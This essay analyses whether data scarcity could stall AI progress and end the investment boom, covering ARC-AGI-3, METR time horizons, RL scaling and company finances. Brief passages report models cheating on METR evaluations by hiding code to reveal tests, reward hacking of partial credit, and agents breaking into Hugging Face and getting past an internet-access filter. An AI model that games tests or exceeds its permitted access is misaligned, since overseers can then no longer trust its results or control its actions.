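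ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The best score reported at its release in March 2026 was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the best score to 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

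The scoring makes the starting point look lower than it was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, capped at 100%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level scores only 1% for it.

Astra's 62.7% comes from the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did, since with OpenAI's features it scored 96.7% even at the lowest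 reasoning setting.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains mathematics problems hard enough to challenge specialists. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. OpenAI gives the score as 98%.

These results refute any claim that progress on such tasks had already halted, but they can't show how many examples the tasks require, because developers do not disclose what data and computation they used. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

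ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a trained model needs in a new game. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Russell's contrast between a child who needs one picture and a machine that needs thousands therefore no longer holds for this kind of learning, if we leave out the model's earlier training. The games are also simpler than most real situations, because ARC Prize designed them with fixed rules and definite goals.

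*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes much smaller networks, with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training, that achieved competitive results on earlier ARC puzzles. They relied on a refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly revises its solution to one puzzle in response to feedback. On these puzzles, computation during solving could replace much of the usual training data.

### How exponential cost returns as search

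A checker lets a developer discard failed attempts, but those attempts still use computation. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is q^n, and the model needs 1/q^n attempts on average to succeed.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Average attempts | Success at 99.9% per step | Average attempts |
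|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.66% | About 150 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | About 23,000 | 37% | 2.7 |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, every 69 additional steps double the number of attempts needed. The computation needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, whereas the argument for an AI winter requires this growth in human data.

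The growth is exponential only if accuracy per step stays the same. To do a task ten times as long with the same overall success rate, a model has to make a tenth as many mistakes per step. Under a power law, that takes 100 times as much data if the exponent is 0.5 and 10 billion times as much if it is 0.1. Both requirements grow polynomially with the length of the task, but nobody could meet the larger one.

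Checking intermediate results reduces the work much further. Suppose a program checks a 1,000-step task after every 100 steps, and the model repeats only the parts that fail. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, each part takes an average of 2.7 attempts, and the whole task takes about 2,700 steps. Without the intermediate checks, the task would take about 23,000 complete attempts, or 23 million steps. Programmers can often check their work this way by testing each function separately. As with parity, though, somebody has to know what the intermediate results should be.

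### How success falls with the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how their success rate declines as tasks get longer. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of which involve software. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to this human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

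The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 17-fold a year.

The longest horizons are very uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's test took people eight hours or more. Lee notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

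Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, proposed a simple explanation of the decline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its chance of success is

success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Each further h minutes halves the chance of success, as in radioactive decay. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that it was four to six times shorter.

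Ord later withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's original formula when k is 1, and the failure rate falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. METR uses a logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), which declines still more slowly on long tasks. The table compares the three curves, with k = 0.7 and b = 0.86 chosen so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

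| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Hamilton's curve, k = 0.7 | METR's curve, b = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the horizon | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 100 times the horizon | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.000003% | 2% |

Hamilton's curve and METR's are almost the same for short tasks but give very different success rates for long ones. Under METR's curve, the success rate falls only as a power of task length, so a model would still occasionally complete a task 100 times as long as its horizon. METR has too few very long tasks for its data to show which curve is right in that range.

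*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) analyses a further difficulty mathematically. The curves average over many tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of four hours. Average success is then 28% on four-hour tasks and 13% on eight-hour tasks, but a single constant failure rate that fits the 28% would predict only 8% at eight hours. So the failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task.

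Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the two shorter attempts should both succeed about as often as the longer one does. In METR's older data, the five leading models succeeded on both shorter attempts more often than on the longer one. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task. It could mean that the risk rises as a task goes on, or that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

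This matters for search because retrying helps only if failure is partly due to chance. A model with a 12% success rate could have a 12% chance on every task and need about eight attempts. Or it could always solve 12% of the tasks and never solve the rest, however many times it tries. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A hard task may therefore need many more attempts than the average success rate suggests.

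### How little a long attempt teaches

In training, rare success also means that each attempt provides little information. During pre-training, a model gets a correction for every token. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single mark. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, divides the problem into two factors:

bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample

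Longer attempts yield fewer samples per operation. Each sample also carries less information as success becomes rarer, because the model learns very little from a result that was almost certain in advance. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Marking an attempt as a success or failure provides 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, and 0.0007 bits if it succeeds once in 23,000 attempts.

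By comparison, a loss of 2 in pre-training is about 2.9 bits per token, so a 10,000-token passage can carry up to 29,000 bits. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Bits are an imperfect measure of what a model learns, because most of the information in a web page concerns names, wording and other details that don't help with mathematics, while a mark directly concerns whether the method worked. A fixed disadvantage also does not imply exponential growth in the computation needed. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same gain, each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. That growth is exponential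 only if tasks get longer while the model's accuracy per step stays the same, so that successes keep getting rarer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. A developer can improve a reasoning model either by training it more or by letting it write more before it answers. Ord found that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gave the same gain as 100 times as much writing. He concluded that further increases in training would soon become impractical, and that most future gains from this approach would need longer and more expensive answers.

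Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is limited, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A developer may need very long answers to first reach a new level, but much shorter or cheaper ones a year later. This makes the running cost look less permanent, but it does not show that the next level will be affordable.

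### Making success less rare

Developers can reduce the computation that search requires by giving the model problems that it solves some of the time. If the model makes a group of 16 attempts at each question and its success rate is one in 23,000, only about one group in 1,450 contains a right answer, and the model learns nothing from the others. At a success rate of 10%, more than 80% of groups contain at least one right answer.

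The model already solves some problems before this training, mainly because it was pre-trained on human text, which contains many worked solutions. R1-Zero began at about 16% on AIME problems, so a group of 16 attempts would contain two or three right answers on average. The method therefore still depends on pre-training, although it needs little new text itself.

A graded curriculum starts with easy problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. AlphaZero had one automatically because it played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. If problems do not come in graded versions, a developer can shorten them. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to complete, and reveals less of it as the model improves. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will correctly complete the last 69 steps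 of a 1,000-step solution about half the time. This method works only on problems for which a complete solution is already available.

Partial credit rewards the model for progress. A program that passes 15 of 20 tests might earn 0.75 instead of nothing, so a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt. But the model may learn to collect the credit without doing the task. Models already use such shortcuts when only the final result counts. In June METR (2026) could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests it had to pass. More training attempts do not help if the checking program rewards the wrong thing, and people have to find and close each loophole. A formal proof checker leaves far less room for cheating than a list of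 tests.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and sometimes made them lose rare ones.

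For example, if the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving a given one at least once in 256 attempts at it. Training might raise its success rate to 60% on one problem and reduce it to zero on the other. The trained model is then much more useful with one attempt, but it can never solve the second problem, however often it tries.

Two replies appeared within months. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model given hundreds of attempts often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. They found that trained models kept their advantage when they counted only attempts with sound reasoning. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer on more varied tasks and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed at every attempt.

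*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses artificial tasks, in which the researchers controlled everything the model had seen, to help reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do and pre-training had covered the basic elements. It added little when the problems were already easy or far too hard.

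The distinction matters less in practice than it might seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has no useful ability, and raising the rate to one in two gives its users a new one. AlphaZero also shows that such training can produce skill that was in no human data. But language models need successes to learn from, and their first successes depend on pre-training. If training on attempts can extend a model's abilities only a little beyond what it learned from text, running out of text would eventually slow progress in mathematics too, unless each round of training can build on the last.

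### Tasks without a cheap check

Many important tasks have results that no program can check. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but it takes years, so nobody could run millions of trials as DeepSeek ran millions of attempts. The quality of a new research direction may be clear only after a decade. People may never agree on what makes an essay or a political compromise successful. Developers can train a second network to predict people's preferences, as DeepSeek did for general requests, but a model may then learn to get high scores from that network without giving better answers.

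A central question is therefore how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to these. AlphaZero's skills did not carry over at all. Each game needed its own training, and a network trained for chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Language models' skills carry over more, since the same model writes proofs, programs and letters, but they do so unevenly. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. METR's original paper had found that models struggled when there was no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information themselves.

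In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

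Models also do worse in daily work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that models complete 80% of real research tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends predict task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The size of the gap is approximate because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests, and the benchmark figures are extrapolations.

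OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate roughly doubled in seven months, so work outside benchmarks is improving too. The rate also falls slowly as tasks get longer. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the rate should have fallen from 46% to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A programming task in a company can be much harder to check than one in a benchmark, because the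 new code has to work with everything already there.

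## Whether rising data needs could end the present AI boom

Developers can often buy substitutes for human data, so a shortage of it mainly means that investors pay more for each improvement. They may keep paying for years, or they may stop long before the technology reaches any limit.

### From data to money

Suppose each equal gain in performance takes ten times as much data, and ten times as much computation to use it. If these inputs grow by a factor g each year, the time between gains is

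years per gain = ln(10) / ln(g)

| Growth in inputs per year | Years per gain | Gains in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 times | 24 | 0.4 |

Progress is steady only while inputs grow exponentially. The first two rows roughly match the recent growth of training computation and of AI chip sales. If growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold, the next gain would take four times as long, but models would still improve. This slowdown would not be an AI winter unless investors also withdrew.

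Cheaper hardware reduces the cost of larger training runs, but they remain expensive. If a training run costs $1 billion today, a run three gains later, which needs 1,000 times the inputs, would cost $1 trillion at today's prices. If inputs grow fivefold a year, those three gains take 4.3 years. If input prices also halve every two years, the last run would cost about $226 billion.

AI spending is growing so fast that its growth must slow within a few years, even if data turns out to be plentiful. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected to invest roughly $380 billion in 2025 (Storm, 2025, *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*). Tom's Hardware gave a slightly higher total for that year and put their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion, an increase of 77%. At that rate, the four companies would invest $7.1 trillion in 2030, equal to about 18% of the entire US economy in 2032,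 based on figures in The Week's *The AI bubble*.

Investors can lose a great deal of money in a mere slowdown, because share prices depend on expected growth. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth

price = next year's profit / (required return − expected growth)

An investor who wants a 10% return and expects profits to grow by 7% a year forever will pay 33 times next year's profit. If expected growth falls to 4%, the investor will pay only 17 times. The price halves even though profits are still rising, so a company that sells new shares to pay for data centres raises half as much money for the same stake. Storm reports that in November 2025 American shares as a whole cost more than 40 times their average profits over the previous ten years, close to the record of 44 from December 1999.

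### How earlier warnings turned out

In his 2018 appraisal of deep learning, Marcus wrote that it might be approaching a wall and that exaggerated promises risked another AI winter. He thought the whole field could lose popularity and funding if driverless cars proved unsafe or never became fully autonomous. Driverless cars did disappoint, but funding for the rest of AI grew, so one prominent failure was not enough to cause a winter.

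Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision and robotics, was more confident. In a May 2018 blog post, *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*, he argued that leading researchers were losing enthusiasm, that results were not keeping up with the enormous growth in computation, and that self-driving cars were in trouble. He was right about the cars and the rising cost of computation, but wrong to doubt that scaling would work. Language models improved greatly over the next few years as developers gave them more data and computation. Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock-market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to date. A forecast without a date can't be refuted by waiting, but after eight years it is clear that a winter was not "well on its way" in 2018.

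Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that bigger models still lacked real comprehension and could not be trusted. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 a year later, and both could do many things that earlier models could not. His point about trust has held up better, since language models still produce false statements in a confident tone. Developers have also moved some way towards the hybrid systems he recommended by connecting models to search engines, program interpreters and proof checkers.

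In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported, largely from unnamed sources, that the gains from larger pre-training runs were shrinking. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next model, was a smaller advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. That was probably accurate, since Orion was expensive and only modestly better when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. AI as a whole did not stall, though many readers had concluded that it was about to. OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a method Reuters had described as the laboratories' new path. Scores on checkable tasks rose steeply over the next two years.

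Each of these warnings identified a real weakness in one product or method, but developers then found another way to improve their models, or investors moved their money elsewhere. The four failed warnings are not independent tests, though, because a single long boom refutes every warning made during it. The collapse that Drew McDermott described in 1984 also did not begin until three years later.

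### Revenue and spending at the end of 2026

The most recent figures for OpenAI come from a December 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. They rest largely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to its report *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

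| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Reuters |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources, in Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's computing commitments to the end of the decade | About $750 billion | Wall Street Journal, in Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | The Week |
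| Anthropic's projected spending on computing and infrastructure | Over $900 billion | The Week |
| Borrowing by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 | $214 billion, up from $83 billion in 2025 | The Week |
| Nvidia's profit in its last year | Over $120 billion | The Week |

OpenAI calculates its annualized revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, so a few good weeks can raise the figure before the money is earned. It was $50 billion in both September and November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter.

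The sources blamed much of the shortfall on a new model, GPT-6.2, which had a mixed reception. Sales had surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September. If this account is right, OpenAI's revenue depends heavily on each new model being clearly better than the last, so a shortage of data could affect investors within months. But there is no evidence that a lack of data caused GPT-6.2's problems. Some of the missing customers may also have gone to Anthropic, in which case the industry did not lose their spending.

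OpenAI would struggle to meet its commitments if growth paused for long. If it pays the $750 billion evenly over four years, computing will cost about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If revenue stayed flat and all of it went to computing, those reserves would cover the shortfall for slightly less than a year. The payments probably start lower and rise later, which would give the company more time.

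Anthropic grew much faster, with revenue in the first half of 2026 nearly 14 times that of a year earlier. The Week describes the company as barely profitable by one accounting measure and losing $80 billion by another. Its stock-market listing raised a record $81 billion. Investors were nervous but kept buying the shares, which at one point fell below their opening price and later rose to 45% above it.

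### Why investors might withdraw

Russell warned in 2024 that investors might rush to pull out, and in February 2026 he pointed to about $3 trillion of investment without matching returns. Returns are usually low early in a period of heavy building, so this gap doesn't prove that the money is lost. Judging the risk requires estimating how fast revenue would have to grow to close the gap.

Published estimates of the revenue the AI industry needs differ widely. Storm cites J.P. Morgan, a bank, which calculated that the industry needs $650 billion a year to earn a 10% return on the investment expected through 2030, and Bain, a consultancy, which put the revenue needed by 2030 at $2 trillion and expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. The Week gives a figure of $3.5 trillion a year by 2032.

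At their most recent reported rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $73 billion a year in revenue. To supply all the required revenue themselves, they would have to grow by 73% a year to reach $650 billion in 2030, or by 91% a year to reach $3.5 trillion in 2032. In practice, cloud and software companies would earn part of it. Anthropic has recently grown far faster than either rate, but no company could rely on nearly doubling its sales six years in a row, and investors have to pay for the data centres before that revenue arrives.

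Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the bubble must burst. He gives four reasons:

1. Revenue will not cover the cost of the data centres, partly because cheap Chinese models will push prices down.
2. Companies will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
3. Shortages of electricity, equipment and skilled workers will delay construction.
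4. More data and more chips bring diminishing returns, because language models match patterns and lack a proper model of the world.

Only the last of these concerns data. The second may be more dangerous to lenders. A company that buys $100 billion of chips must earn $20 billion a year after running costs to recover the price over five years, or $40 billion a year if the chips last only two and a half years. But the chips lose their value because better ones appear, and those better chips also make the next gain in performance cheaper.

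Construction delays could slow progress as much as a lack of data could. Storm expects the time to build a very large data centre to rise from about two years to seven or more. Local opposition adds to the delay. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). If computing power can grow only 1.5-fold a year, the wait for each gain lengthens to 5.7 years, however much data a company has.

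Some of Storm's figures don't support such a firm conclusion. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, and gives this as about 4 million people, but the correct number is 40 million. At the minimum price he quotes, $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, more than three times the roughly $3 billion he attributes to paying users. He uses the lower figure to argue that demand from outside the AI industry is small.

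He also argues that answers are becoming more expensive to produce. The price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but the number of tokens in a typical business query rose from under 220 in 2021 to about 22,000. These figures imply that the cost of a query roughly doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9 cents. That increase is a problem for a company that gives most answers away, but it matters little if the longer answer saves an employee ten minutes.

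The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, was more cautious in its third report, published in November 2026. The panel had 12 members, including Norvig. According to Constantin, it found that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data was running short and computation for the leading models cost too much. It also found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but that the economic benefits did not yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns.

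The panel did not forecast a winter, though. It expected developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all twelve of the panel's main findings, which include fears of a financial bubble and a statement that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. If that pace continues, the panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising. Its findings support the premise that data is scarce much more strongly than the conclusion that progress will stop.

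Lenders have already become more cautious. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, pays about 7% interest on most of its debt, backed by contracts with reliable customers. But buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). On $1 billion of borrowing, that raises annual interest from about $70 million to at least $150 million, so a data centre that would have been profitable at the lower rate may never get built.

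Stock-market investors have been slower to react. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings argued in October 2025 that AI was in a financial bubble. Over the following year, AI companies' shares rose by more than 25%. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) replied that the gap between spending and returns had widened and that investors would probably run out of patience. Many people in the industry agree. At a conference in November 2026, 80% of respondents to a poll by the newsletter Newcomer thought AI was in a bubble that would deflate in 2027 or later. They were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming listing, so believing there is a bubble evidently doesn't stop people from investing in it.

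### Why the boom might last

In a 2020 lecture called *The Third AI Summer*, Henry Kautz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, counted two past winters, one more than Haigh does, and thought a third unlikely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks progress could stall but considers this the less likely outcome. His judgement concerns the technology, and investors could still lose money if progress continued but cost too much.

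The growth in use is stronger evidence, because Kautz spoke almost three years before ChatGPT existed. According to The Week, 25% of American businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. Three-quarters still did not, so sales could grow for some time even if models stopped improving. A company doesn't need a better model if it hasn't yet changed its procedures to use the good one it already has.

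Programming has become a large market for the general-purpose models that Storm expects to fail. Anthropic overtook OpenAI largely by selling coding and office tools that run on its general language models. Storm makes an exception for specialized tools, including those that write code, which he expects to pay off without huge data centres. But the line between a useful specialized tool and an unprofitable general model is less clear than it was in 2025.

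A shortage of data might even improve some companies' finances. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and spends $25 billion on running its models and $40 billion on developing the next one, so it loses $15 billion. If nobody can build a much better model, it can stop developing new ones and make a profit of $25 billion. At present no company dares to stop, because its rivals would overtake it, but a limit on data would affect all of them.

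This works only if the company can keep its prices up. Once models stop improving, rivals have time to catch up, and customers can switch to the cheapest one. If competition halves the price and sales do not increase, the company's revenue falls to $25 billion, all of which goes to running its models, leaving no profit. Chip makers would suffer in either case, since their sales depend on the race continuing. Customers would get a good, cheap product, and the people who had paid for the data centres would bear most of the losses.

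### The 1980s and today

Like the present AI boom, the expert-system boom depended on money paid in advance, but the two industries differ in almost every other respect. The figure for the size of the 1980s industry comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The figure for private investment comes from Stanford's yearly AI Index, which The Decoder covers in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*.

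| | Expert systems in the 1980s | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the industry | From a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988 | About $725 billion of planned investment by four companies in 2026 alone |
| Who paid | Governments, large companies and private investors | Mainly technology companies, from profits and increasingly from loans, plus $285.9 billion of private investment in the US in 2025 (The Decoder) |
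| Revenue | Sales of Lisp machines, software tools and consulting, included in the billions above | About $73 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together, besides sales of chips and cloud computing |
| Users | Specialists in large companies | 25% of US businesses (The Week) and 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025 (Storm) |
| Cost of adding competence | Specialists wrote and revised every rule, separately for each field | One model serves many fields, but each general gain may take many times the inputs |
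| Substitutes for the scarce input | Few, because most fields lacked the data for statistical methods | More computation, longer reasoning, synthetic text and marked attempts |
| Substitutes for the product | Conventional software, and ordinary workstations in place of Lisp machines | Cheaper models, including Chinese ones and ones that anyone can download |

The most important difference between expert systems and today's chatbots is the number of users. Expert systems lost their market partly because few customers could maintain them, while anyone who can type can use a chatbot. The developer updates the model for everyone at once and spreads the cost over millions of people.

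The most worrying similarity is that equipment sellers depend on customers who do not yet make money. Lisp machine companies sold to businesses that hoped to profit from expert systems. Today Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies, which rent them to OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Storm compares such circular deals to those of the late 1990s, when suppliers and customers propped up each other's share prices. Because of these ties, a disappointment at one company could reduce sales at several others.

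Because the present boom is so large, a crash would do more harm but be less likely to destroy the field. Storm calculates that spending on computers and software, much of it for data centres, accounted for almost half of American economic growth in the second quarter of 2025. According to The Week, AI-linked companies now make up around 30% of the value of all American shares. A fall in their price would hurt pension savers who have never used a chatbot, whereas the Lisp machine makers were too small to have that effect.

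### A market crash and a research winter

A crash in share prices can happen within weeks, whereas an AI winter lasts for years. The dot-com crash shows the difference. The main American share index lost 49% of its peak value and many internet companies closed, but internet use kept growing every year. Online shops and search engines that survived became some of the world's largest companies.

AI could still be well funded after a severe crash in spending. If the four companies halved their planned investment of $725 billion, they would spend about $363 billion, slightly less than in 2025. Several years at that level would be a sharp fall in funding, but researchers would have far more computing power than at any time before 2025. Bankrupt data-centre companies would probably sell or rent out their chips cheaply, which would help universities and small developers for as long as the chips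 were worth running.

In one respect, AI research is more vulnerable to a loss of investment than it was in the 1980s, when universities did much of the leading work. Today, a small number of American and Chinese organizations develop the leading models, as the AI100 panel found. In the American companies, the same investors fund the research and the data centres, so a crash could close whole research groups within months. Governments might replace some of the money, since they increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and armies already use it in combat. But governments also had military reasons to fund AI in the 1980s, and DARPA still wound down its Strategic Computing programme.

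A crash alone would also be weak evidence that data had run out. Higher interest rates, a price war or a failed stock market listing could cause one while models were still improving quickly. In a data shortage, the leading models of several companies would improve more slowly at the same time, despite larger budgets, and customers would lose interest afterwards.

OpenAI interrupted training in 2026 because it could not reliably control its models, not because it lacked data to train them. It paused part of its training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. It paused more in September, after further incidents, including one in which an agent got past a filter on internet access. Investors might still see the same effect on revenue, since a company earns nothing from a model that is too risky to release or too expensive to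 train.
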